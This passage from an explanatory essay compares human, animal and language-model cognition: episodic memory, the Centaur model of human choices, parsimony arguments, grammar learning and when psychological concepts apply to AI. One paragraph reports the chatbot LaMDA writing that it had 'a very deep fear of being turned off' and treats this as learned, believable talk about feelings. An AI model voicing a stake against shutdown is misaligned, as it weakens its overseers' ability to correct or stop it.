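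Boyle and Blomkvist (2024) review such systems in *Elements of episodic memory* and conclude that the systems have some key features of episodic memory but differ from it in important respects. The systems seem to do better at learning quickly, exploring, and acting on information from much earlier. This suggests that episodic memory may have been useful to animals because it let them learn fast in new places where rewards are rare. However, Boyle and Blomkvist caution that researchers still have to separate the memory's contribution from that of the rest of the program.

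### The context window and the external store

A language model's context window works differently. Each time the model produces a token, it scores the earlier tokens in the window for relevance and combines information from those that score highly, without changing its weights. Once the conversation ends or outgrows the window, the model can't access the lost text unless other software has saved it.

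This makes the window look like working memory, but human working memory holds only about three or four items at once, and people lose them quickly if they stop attending to them. A window can hold a whole book word for word. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* therefore treats the window as a way of keeping information available, but without human limits. It also states that the window shows no interference between items, which seems too strong. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that language models of the time used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, though possibly for other reasons.

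In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2026) made a language model's memory for exact words fade, as it does in people. The model learned language better but predicted people's reading times less accurately. So a model with a more human-like mechanism can match human behaviour less well, at least on one measure.

The chatbot that left nuts out of a recipe most likely used an external store. In a common design, the software divides saved text into passages, and a network converts each passage into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When the user sends a message, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the context window.

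The kind of memory such a store resembles depends on what the software saves. The note "allergic to nuts" is closer to semantic memory, because it records the fact without the occasion on which the user mentioned it. A dated log of the whole conversation is closer to episodic memory. We could test the difference as researchers test dogs and dolphins, by asking an unexpected question, such as what the user was cooking when the allergy came up. A chatbot could find the answer in the log but not in the note.

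| Feature of episodic memory | Experience replay | Context window | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records particular events | Yes | Yes, if the text describes them | Only if it saves more than bare facts |
| Records when they happened | Not usually | Order of the text, and any dates in it | Yes, if entries have dates |
| Lasts beyond the occasion | Until newer records replace it | No | Yes |
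| Guides a decision directly | No | Yes | Yes, once the software finds the entry |
| Involves conscious reliving | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

An external store of dated logs has the most of these features, and it would probably pass a verbal version of the jay test. But it keeps exact copies, while people partly reconstruct the past each time they remember it and often get details wrong. The chatbot's store therefore does little to explain why a witness misremembers the colour of a car.

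### Coarse and fine comparisons

Whether two memories are of the same kind depends on the comparison's level of detail, which philosophers call its grain. At a coarse grain, memory is any lasting effect of the past on how something responds later. By that definition, a foam mattress that keeps a sleeper's shape for a minute has memory, and so does almost everything else. At a fine grain, memory might require a human hippocampus, so jays would lack it. With still more detail, no two people would have the same kind of memory.

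Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* cites a similar remark by Zenon Pylyshyn that a model with no restrictions on its mechanism is just a Turing machine, and one with every possible restriction is a whole human being.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale accused defenders of multiple realisation of getting the answer they want by changing the grain, or level of detail, partway through an argument. To say that an octopus and a person share the state of hunger, these defenders must ignore many differences in what the two eat and how they look for food, yet they must count small differences to say that the two brains are in different states.

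Lawrence Shapiro raised a related problem in 2000, using corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design work in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull the cork. A waiter's corkscrew, with its single lever, and a winged one, with two arms and gears, do work differently, but then it is hard to find anything interesting that is true of both. They both remove corks, but all corkscrews do that by definition.

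Shapiro concluded that multiple realisation faces a dilemma. Two systems realise a capacity differently only if they differ in ways that matter to it, but if they do, we should not expect to find informative laws that hold for both. By this argument, a jay and a chatbot either remember in the same way or have little in common except that both "remember". A later book, Polger and Shapiro (2016), casts doubt on how widespread multiple realisation is in the cognitive sciences.

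Wings show that the second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A pigeon and an airliner fly by importantly different mechanisms, since only the pigeon gets thrust from its wings. Yet both stall if they tilt their wings too steeply, and this is not true by definition. Shapiro could fairly reply that the two work in the same way where lift is concerned. But this means that two systems can be alike for one purpose and different for another, so we need not give a single verdict on the whole capacity.

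How alike two mechanisms must be therefore depends on what we want to explain. To predict whether a chatbot's advice will reflect what a user said last week, we only need to know that it keeps a lasting record and uses it. To predict whether it will confuse two similar conversations, we need to know how it searches its records. Testing a dementia drug requires a much closer match to human memory, down to the cells on which the drug acts, so medical researchers may be able to use mice but not chatbots.

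Boyle (2022) defends this sort of pluralism in *Episodic memory in animals*, arguing that whether animals have episodic memory depends on the scientific context. Once we have decided what to explain, the facts determine whether two mechanisms are alike enough. A researcher who fixes the question before running the test therefore can't choose the level of detail that gives the answer they like.

### Centaur as a test case

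A system can predict how well people will remember something without remembering the way they do. In *Towards a psychology of machines* (2025), ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rated how memorable certain confusing sentences were. People later read the same sentences and took a surprise memory test, and the chatbots' ratings matched people's performance well.

The most ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour this way is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it from the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including studies of memory, learning and decision-making, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done before. They kept Llama's original weights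 fixed and trained only added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

They trained the model on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69. Raising e to the power of minus the score converts it back into a typical probability.

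| | Average −log p | Typical probability of the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, each built for one kind of task | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model. It also beat them when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option. The 64 per cent accuracy that news reports often give for Centaur comes from a single study of economic games, and it matches the 64 per cent in the table only by coincidence. In the same study, Centaur correctly predicted an artificial player's choices only 35 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned something specific to people.

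The psychologist Russ Poldrack called Centaur "pretty impressive" in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, an article in The New York Times. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, not as the theory itself. But they do call it a model of human cognition, and they report that its internal activity predicts brain activity better than Llama's does. Many critics object that it models only behaviour.

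### Prediction without the human process

Memory provides one of the clearest objections. When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested the AI model Centaur, it could repeat up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's reaction times also differed considerably from human ones. In *Centaur* (2025), Bowers's group argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment.

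Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a model that can fit any pattern doesn't explain why people show one pattern and not another. No serious theory of memory allows episodic memories to become easier to recall over time, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn either pattern if someone trained it on invented data.

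Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which one of two options pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds switch after 50 rounds. The rule "same as last time" predicts most of a player's choices, since players rarely switch, but it never adapts if it plays the game itself. When Centaur played using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that now paid off less often. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's play was human-like in another game, but Namazova and colleagues found clear differences from people in that game too.

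Centaur may rely partly on such regularities in people's choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, and Liu and Ding conclude that it does not really understand the instructions. The false order is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the text still contained the person's earlier answers, which were not all "J", and a sensible predictor would rely on those instead. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute points out in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Centaur did best with the proper instructions, though he thinks the burden of proof has shifted to its defenders.

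*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) compares Centaur with people on a game called the two-step task. The player picks one of two rockets and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other one. Suppose a rocket flies to the less likely planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will pick the same rocket again, while one who plans will switch to the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet. People and Centaur both mix the two strategies.

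The paper derives four requirements from theories of how people do this. The player must update the value of each option after each reward, combine the odds of each flight with the value of each planet, keep information available between choice and reward, and have a limited working memory. Centaur meets only the third, so it scores 0.17 out of 1 for similarity of mechanism, compared with 0.96 for similarity of behaviour. The paper uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring the human mechanism from the matching behaviour.

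Other language models also received a description of the task in an external store, without being trained on people's choices. They scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far behind Centaur's 0.51. But when information about the current round's reward was removed from the store, the scores of the two models retested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. The other models may therefore have needed help that people do not get, so their original scores are weak evidence that human-like choices are easy to produce.

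The low score for mechanism also depends on how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same. Centaur fails the first requirement because its weights stay fixed during the game. Yet Demircan and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, a closely related model, tracked prediction errors in its internal activity while its weights stayed fixed. If Centaur does the same, it may update values much as people do but store them differently. Nobody has shown that it does, and the low score is based on how Centaur was built rather than on a search of its internal activity. Centaur's lack of a human limit on working memory is harder to dispute, because it can repeat 256 digits.

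Centaur can still help psychologists find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues had another language model suggest a rule for how people chose: they count the good ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted people's choices less well than Centaur did. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. A model that weighed both the number of good ratings and the best expert's rating fitted as well as Centaur. The comparison with Centaur showed how much the first rule had left unexplained, and it could have done so even if Centaur worked nothing like a mind.

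## Language and whether a shared origin matters

Centaur's choices match people's because researchers trained it on millions of human choices. A chimpanzee may behave as we do because both species inherited the behaviour, and the process behind it, from an ancestor that lived six to eight million years ago. A language model shares no ancestor with us, but it learns from text that people wrote, which might link it to us in another way. Language is a good test of this idea because these models learn from it and linguists have described in detail what human speakers know.

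### Counting evolutionary changes

Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, asks when facts about ourselves are evidence about another species. Suppose that people and chimpanzees both pick a stick of the right length to reach some food. People do it by working out what length they need. Chimpanzees might do the same, or they might use another process, such as a habit built up by trial and error.

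Sober borrows biologists' method for reconstructing family trees, which is to prefer the hypothesis that requires the fewest changes along the branches. Suppose the distant ancestors of both species did not choose sticks, and so had neither M nor A.

- If both species use M, one change is enough. M appeared once, before the lineages split, and both species inherited it.
- If people use M and chimpanzees use A, there must have been at least two changes. Either each process appeared on its own branch, or A appeared first and M later replaced it in our lineage.

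By this count, a shared process is the simpler explanation. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses this argument to defend attributing minds like ours to our close relatives, and Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, uses it to show that simplicity can be a reason to prefer the "higher" explanation. Both treat homology as evidence about a process, whereas Krickel and Goddu make it part of the definition of a capacity.

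The argument from shared ancestry has limits even among animals. Some ants raid other colonies and put the captured young to work, which biologists have called slave-making. This behaviour evolved separately in ants and people, so explaining it requires two evolutionary changes whether or not the psychological processes are the same. Shared processes would also require no fewer changes than different ones if we know that two species produce a behaviour with different neural machinery. Finally, the argument supports attributing only those capacities that the shared behaviour requires. If chimpanzees did nothing that required theory of mind, their relationship to us would not be a reason to credit them with it.

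| Pair | Fewest changes if both use M | Fewest changes if only people use M |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, inherited behaviour | 1 | 2 |
| Human and ant, behaviour that evolved separately | 2 | 2 |
| Human and language model | 2 | 2 |

The last row stretches the method, since training is not an evolutionary change. But M had to arise once in human evolution, and whatever the model uses had to arise separately in training, so assuming that the model uses M doesn't reduce the number of changes we have to posit. This removes one reason for thinking that the model uses M, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't. Sober doubts that we can extrapolate from ourselves to computers, because we "constructed them so that they produce certain behaviors". He still thinks we can investigate what causes a computer's behaviour as we would any other scientific question.

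Having fewer changes matters because relatives tend to share traits. Suppose the common ancestor was equally likely to use M or A, and each lineage had a 10 per cent chance of switching to the other process. If people use M, the probability that chimpanzees do too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a more distant relative, with a 40 per cent chance of a switch in each lineage, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, barely better than chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why de Waal's argument usually works best for close relatives.

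Philosophers used to object that inferring other minds from one's own means generalising from a single case. Sober replies that the problem is whether the cases are connected, not the size of the sample. We learn nothing about the colours in one urn by drawing a thousand balls from an unconnected urn, but if someone filled both urns from the same sack, we can learn something about the second from even one ball drawn from the first.

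### The same solution reached twice

Two species can also resemble each other because they faced similar problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares scrub jays with cuttlefish, whose lineage separated from that of jays and humans more than 550 million years ago. Cuttlefish also live with an unreliable food supply, and they appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. If both animals have episodic-like memory, it may well have evolved twice. A machine that faced the same problem might then develop a similar memory independently.

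Independent cases also help show which features are essential to a capacity. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make this point about sentience, the capacity to feel, in an essay on York University's news site YFile (2023). Lenses have evolved repeatedly in the eyes of unrelated animals, which is good evidence that they matter to vision. If researchers found the same kind of processing in sentient vertebrates, octopuses and insects, they would have some idea what to look for in a machine. Studying more monkeys and rats would help less, because mammals probably all inherited sentience from one ancestor.

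The philosopher Paul Griffiths warns that convergence is harder to establish than common descent, because we have to know what problem a trait solved. Animals change their surroundings as they evolve, so the problem may not have existed in its present form when the trait appeared. We do know the problem for a language model, because engineers specified that it should predict the next token and later produce answers that people or automatic checkers reward. A child faces a somewhat different problem. It needs to understand what people mean and get them to do things, and it can use sight, touch and other people's reactions to work out what words are about. The two problems overlap most in grammar, since a learner that ignores grammar will do badly at both.

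### Human text as a common cause

Common descent is only one way for two things to become correlated. Sober points out that students of the same teacher tend to resemble each other even if they are unrelated. People learn their language from other people, and language models learn it from what people have written, so both have human speakers as teachers.

How much a shared origin matters depends on how much is passed on. Two students may hand in the same correct answers even though one learned the teacher's method and the other copied the teacher's answer sheet. Both sets of answers come from the teacher, but only the first student reached them in the teacher's way. Similarly, training on text might give a model the structure that produced the text, as the Othello network acquired an internal representation of the board from lists of moves, or it might give the model only the outward signs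 of that structure.

Andrews and Birch call the second possibility the gaming problem. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that a chatbot called LaMDA was sentient, partly because it wrote that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". But LaMDA's training text contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so it could have written that without being afraid or intending to deceive.

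The problem also applies to facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors. When a trainee presses too hard, the robot registers the pressure and produces a pained expression modelled on a typical human response. That expression is good evidence of pain in a human, but in the robot it shows only that the designers successfully reproduced it.

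Animals don't present this difficulty. Biologists treat tending wounds, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus, as markers of pain, and an octopus that does these things did not learn to do them by reading about the markers. The forum post *Should ChatGPT make us downweight our belief in the consciousness of non-human animals?* asks whether fish and insects might also behave in complicated ways without consciousness, as its author believes chatbots do. The same difference answers this question. Several replies point out that chatbots learned by imitating people, while fish went through many of the same evolutionary pressures as we did.

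Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker stops being evidence once a system can game it. This is convincing for reports of fear but too strong as a rule about all behaviour. Fear causes a person to say "I'm afraid", but a system can learn to produce those words without being afraid. Grammar is different because it is a pattern in the words themselves. A model that keeps producing grammatical sentences nobody has written before must have learned something about that pattern, even if it represents it in an unfamiliar way. We should therefore expect human text to support comparisons between people and models better for grammar than for fear or pain.

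A machine can also resemble an animal because its makers copied the animal's nervous system. In 2014 researchers tried to copy a nematode worm's nervous system in software, and used the copy to control a Lego robot. Andrews and Birch say that if such a copy of a larger brain showed the usual markers of pain, we should take the possibility of pain seriously. Its makers would have copied the animal's organisation instead of its behaviour, so similar behaviour would be evidence of a similar process even though the machine and the animal share no ancestor.

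### Apes that signed

Before computers could hold a conversation, the dispute about language in nonhumans was about apes. From the 1960s, researchers taught chimpanzees signs from American Sign Language. The best known, Washoe, learned more than a hundred, and reportedly signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herbert Terrace hoped to confirm such results with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. But when he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim's longer strings of signs mostly repeated the same few, and that Nim had often copied what his teacher had just signed. Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim had not learned to form sentences. Defenders of the other ape studies replied that Nim had been taught badly, through drills that did not encourage conversation.

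As with Clever Hans, Nim's teachers supplied much of what he seemed to know. Apes' close relationship to humans could not make up for this, because Sober's count applies only to behaviour that two species share, and nobody had shown that apes shared our ability to combine words by rules. Language models, by contrast, produce nearly faultless grammar but have no ancestry in common with us.

### Piantadosi and his critics

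The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that children could not learn a language as they do without innate constraints on what a grammar can be, which he calls universal grammar. English questions are the usual example. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, we move "is" to the front. A child who heard only such sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake children hardly ever make. They seem to assume from the start that rules depend on phrases and clauses rather than on a word's position in the sentence.

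Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that language models undermine strong claims for innateness because they learned grammar without anyone building grammatical rules into them. He also regards the models as genuine theories of language, which represent it through graded computations and memorised constructions instead of Chomsky's rules. He went further in an earlier version of the paper, writing that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness that Chomsky's school has made.

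Kodner and colleagues first reply that children learn language from much less data than models do. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, and most know fewer than a thousand words at about age three, yet they already largely follow the grammar of their community. Models that need thousands of times as much text do not show that a child could learn a language without innate help.

They then deny that the models are blank slates. In 2020, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained several types of neural network on a few examples that fitted both a rule about phrases and a rule about word order. Some types learned the first rule and others learned the second. None was explicitly programmed to favor either rule, so the bias must have come from their design.

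According to computational learning theory, no method can learn every possible rule from a realistic amount of data in a realistic time, so a learner with little data must favour some rules over others. Kodner and colleagues argue that if engineers ever build a model that learns from as little data as a child does, it will be because the model has suitable biases, and that these would amount to some form of universal grammar.

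This last step goes too far, because the mathematics shows that a child must have biases, but not that they are specific to language. A general preference for grouping things into parts within parts might help a child with music, plans and sentences. Many of Chomsky's opponents accept biases of that kind, so calling every useful bias "universal grammar" would end the dispute by changing the meaning of the term.

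Kodner and colleagues give a reason to doubt that neural networks learn as people do. Young children who have learned the regular past tense apply it too widely and say "feeled" for "felt". Such errors make up 5 to 10 per cent of the relevant forms in several languages. The reverse error, applying an irregular pattern to a regular verb, as in "wang" for "winged", occurs less than 0.2 per cent of the time in English. Neural networks built over several decades, including recent ones, have failed to reproduce this imbalance, even when their overall accuracy was high.

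Finally, they object that a model is not a theory. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy at first predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's did, but it did not explain why they moved that way. We can accept this and still think Piantadosi's argument about innateness has some force. If somebody claims that no general learner could acquire a certain rule from examples, one model that learns it from examples is a counterexample, even if nobody understands how the model works.

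### Tests of grammar

Current models almost always write grammatical English, so the interesting question is what they rely on to do so. Researchers often use BLiMP, a test set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

BLiMP's items on subject-verb agreement are meant to test whether a model follows the structure of a sentence. Kodner and colleagues found that the subject is right next to the verb in two-thirds of them. The rest have another noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." But a model could score 100 per cent on all of them with the rule "agree with the leftmost noun". The same rule solves a set of items on words like "herself", on which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a perfect score.

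Better test items can separate these rules. In "Behind the houses a dog is barking", a model that matched the verb to the leftmost noun would wrongly choose "are". A model that matched it to the nearest noun would get this sentence right but would get "The dog behind the houses is barking" wrong. A model that handles both sentences must be using something other than these two shortcuts.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews the research and finds growing evidence that models learn the nested structure of sentences from training on text. Some of this evidence is causal, like the evidence McGrath and Russin cited, which makes it harder to attribute to a flaw in the test. Millière calls the evidence tentative, but thinks it premature to dismiss the models as imitations of usage that have no bearing on the linguistic competence behind it.

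### Impossible languages

If people have innate biases about grammar, there should be languages that no child could acquire in the normal way. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and would learn such languages just as easily. They inferred that we can learn nothing about human language from the models.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this. They altered English text in more than a dozen ways and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In others they shuffled the words by a fixed rule that depended on the sentence's length, or reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest versions involved counting. In an English-like control, a marker S followed each singular verb, as in "He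 clean S his very messy bookshelf". In the counting version, the marker came four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log p, the kind of score that Centaur received. A model choosing between 20 equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. The models learned English fastest, while random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles. The models also learned the marker's normal position more easily than the position set by counting.

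We learn little from the random shuffles, because five different words can be arranged in 120 orders and no learner, human or artificial, could predict which order comes next. The fixed rules are more informative because they can always be undone. The altered text therefore contains exactly as much information as the original, and a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both. If GPT-2 does worse on the altered text, the difference must come from GPT-2's own biases or limits.

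It is less clear that these biases match human ones. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), Tim Hunter objects that the control does not test for phrases. Its marker stands next to the verb, so GPT-2 may just find short distances easier. A fairer comparison with the counting rule would be a rule that puts the marker after the verb's object. If P marks a plural verb, that rule gives "They clean the house P on Sundays", while counting gives "They clean the house on Sundays P".

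Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. *Anything Goes?* (2025) retrained models on the shuffled versions with a tenth of the text and got the same ranking. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also reports that models learn natural and impossible languages differently. But *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, and sometimes more easily. Perplexity varied far more between real languages than between a language and its impossible versions.

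The studies differ in several ways that could matter. Ziv and colleagues split Wikipedia text into whole words, while Kallini and colleagues used GPT-2's smaller chunks. Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each version to see how much the results varied by chance, but Ziv and colleagues report only enough computing time for one per version. Some of Ziv and colleagues' impossible rules are also very mild. One just swaps the first and third words of every sentence, so a near tie is not surprising.

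The experiments refute the claim that language models cannot favour possible languages, at least in English, but they do not establish that models draw the line between possible and impossible languages where people do. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that learning even some impossible languages makes the models inadequate as accounts of human learning. That would follow if people could not learn those languages at all, but nobody has tested this by raising a child on one. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned invented rules based on counting words, although brain scans suggested that they processed these rules differently from those of real languages. To compare a model with people, we would need to know whether it also processes the two kinds of rule differently, which cannot be determined from a perplexity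 score.

### How much text a child needs

A child who hears up to ten million words a year has heard at most about 40 million by the age of four, when she already speaks in mostly grammatical sentences. The companies behind the strongest current models rarely publish how much text they used, but the makers of several open-weight models do. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, learned from about 36 trillion tokens, or about 900,000 tokens for each of those 40 million words.

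| | Training text (tokens) | Years a child would need to hear as much | Multiple of a four-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion | 330 | about 80 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 1.5 million | 375,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 3.6 million | 900,000 |

A token is on average somewhat shorter than a word, but correcting for this would barely affect gaps this large. The ratio does exaggerate the difference in one respect, because Qwen3's text covers more than a hundred languages, as well as programming, law, medicine and much else that no four-year-old knows. A model may need only a small part of that text to learn English grammar.

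Researchers can find out how much text a model needs by training models on less. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest held since 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words or, in a stricter category, 10 million. The best entries in the first contest did better on its grammar tests and other tasks than some models trained on trillions of words. Millière likewise reports that models trained on only as many words as a child could plausibly hear are sensitive to many points of grammar.

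Before those results appeared, Kodner and colleagues raised two objections that still apply. BLiMP, with its shortcuts, was part of the contest's test data. And 100 million words is what a ten-year-old has heard, whereas children master much of the grammar in question with a third of that. A third possible objection is that the models usually go through their text many times. The settings that Ziv and colleagues report imply that their models processed about 1.6 billion tokens, or some 17 passes through a collection of 90 million. Children hear some phrases and stories repeatedly, but not every sentence.

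These experiments are the most direct way to weigh Piantadosi's argument. A model trained on trillions of words shows that a general learner can acquire grammar given more text than anyone could hear in a thousand lifetimes. This refutes only the claim that grammar can't be learned from examples, no matter how many. The less text a model is trained on, the more directly the result bears on Chomsky's actual claim, which is about children.

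### The same competence by another route

Suppose further research shows that a model represents phrases and clauses much as people do, and uses those representations to choose between "is" and "are". We could then explain its choice of verb the same way we explain a person's. The explanation refers to what is in the system now, so it would be just as true even though the model learned these representations from internet text.

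We could not, however, explain how a child learns grammar by describing how the model did. What else we can infer about a learner also depends on how it acquired grammar. If we know that a four-year-old has mastered the past tense, we can infer that she recently said "feeled", that she understands what most of her sentences are about, and that she could pick up a second language by playing with children who speak it. We cannot infer any of this about a model just because it has the same grammar.

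The same caution applies to capacities that people acquire together with language. A child who can say "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" has usually spent years among people who want, hide and look for things. A model can learn the grammar of "thinks" from text alone, so its correct use of the word is weaker evidence than the child's that it understands what Sally will do.

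## When a psychological concept can be carried over to an AI system

A language model and a four-year-old may both have mastered subject-verb agreement but share little else that goes with knowing a language. On Boyle's (2023) view, whether we should say that both "know English" depends on what we want to explain, though the choice can look like a matter of taste. She took this view of episodic memory, and *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* extends it to all such questions.

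### Why disputes about nonhuman minds stall

In one of Boyle's examples, researchers reported in 2011 that rats will free a caged companion even if they gain nothing by it, and took this as a sign of something like empathy. Sceptics answered that an empathic rat would act only when its companion was distressed, and would walk away if that comforted the trapped rat more. Optimists replied that people don't meet this standard either. Someone may hug a crying friend who hates being touched, and we would still say he did it out of empathy.

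Boyle finds the same pattern in disputes about theory of mind, episodic memory and AI:

1. Early observations suggest that a nonhuman has some capacity that humans have.
2. Sceptics point to actual or possible differences from the human capacity, and conclude that the nonhuman lacks it.
3. Optimists accept the differences, but reply that the sceptics define the capacity too narrowly.
4. It becomes unclear how anyone could settle the matter, or whether anything depends on it.

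One response is to say the dispute is only about words. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. Boyle thinks they often can. Another response is to stop asking about capacities and look for their component mechanisms. But we can't list the components of empathy without deciding what empathy is, and it can be just as hard to agree on whether a rat and a person share a mechanism as on whether they share a capacity.

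### Categories that a science cannot do without

Boyle proposes that when we ask whether a nonhuman has a capacity, we should ask whether its capacity and ours belong to the same natural kind. Gold and electrons are standard examples of natural kinds. The things on someone's desk and kitchen utensils are not, because those groupings reflect only accident or human convenience. "Natural" here means "not arbitrary", so a diamond made in a laboratory is as much a diamond as one from a mine, and machines are not excluded just because people built them.

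Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. Boyle adopts P. D. Magnus's view that a natural kind is a category a science cannot replace without making its explanations and predictions worse. If we find a category that works better, we therefore learn that the supposed kind was not a natural kind.

Boyle doubts that many psychological kinds have a hidden essence, as gold does in its 79 protons. She expects their members to share a cluster of properties, held together by either a common mechanism or a common history. In chickenpox, for example, an itchy rash, a fever and loss of appetite occur together because one virus causes them all. Philosophers call a kind held together by a mechanism in this way a homeostatic property cluster. The vertebrate forelimb is a historical kind, held together by common descent.

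An AI system could share a mechanism with an animal, but the two have no common ancestor. Two AI systems can share a history, though, and Boyle suggests that similar learning histories might be a reason to think they use the same kind of representation.

A category can also have different boundaries in different fields. Boyle uses the philosopher Henry Taylor's example of the bears of Alaska's ABC Islands, which descend from both polar bears and brown bears. They can breed with either, so a geneticist has reason to count them as polar bears. But they are brown and don't live as polar bears do, so an ecologist has reason not to. Both could be right, because they are drawing the boundary for different purposes. Boyle calls this domain mismatch, where a domain is the things and events that a science tries to explain.

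Unlike the two meanings of "duck", the two meanings of "polar bear" are still related, because both arose from attempts to explain what the big white bears of the Arctic have in common. Boyle calls such a provisional grouping an investigative kind. It may turn out to match one natural kind, several or none.

Boyle thinks domain mismatch is common in research on minds. Someone who studies empathy in rats to understand human disorders needs a category based on shared biology, while someone who wants to know why empathy evolves needs one that includes unrelated species under similar selection pressures. Neither has the true definition of empathy, and Boyle thinks that asking whether rats have empathy without any such purpose is something like a category mistake.

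A psychological concept may be faulty even when applied to people. Psychologists describe insight as solving a problem suddenly after getting stuck, often with an "aha!" feeling. They have looked for a special process behind it in animals without finding one, and people may not have one either. The feeling may be only a reaction to thinking that has suddenly become easier. In that case, we could say that insight doesn't exist, that the word covers several unrelated processes, or that insight is a feeling rather than a way of solving problems. Until psychologists choose between these options, we can't use a test to settle whether a machine has human insight.

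### Six conditions

Boyle gives no checklist for AI systems. But her theory, together with work on psychological testing and experiments, suggests six conditions for using a psychological concept in a deep explanation:

1. The system shows a cluster of linked properties and not just a high score on one test.
2. It makes errors like those of humans or animals, and breaks down in similar circumstances.
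3. The properties go together for the same reason in both cases, such as a common mechanism.
4. Predictions based on the concept still hold when researchers intervene on the causes of the behaviour.
5. No rival concept explains and predicts the behaviour better.
6. Researchers say in advance what they want to explain.

The conditions about clusters, their shared basis, rival concepts and purpose come from Boyle. She had already defended the condition about purpose in a talk, *Don't Ask*, writing in its abstract that classification makes sense only when it serves some further theoretical interest. The conditions about errors and interventions are inferred from other researchers' methods, as is the decision to combine all six. Someone who uses a psychological word only as a shallow description need not meet these conditions.

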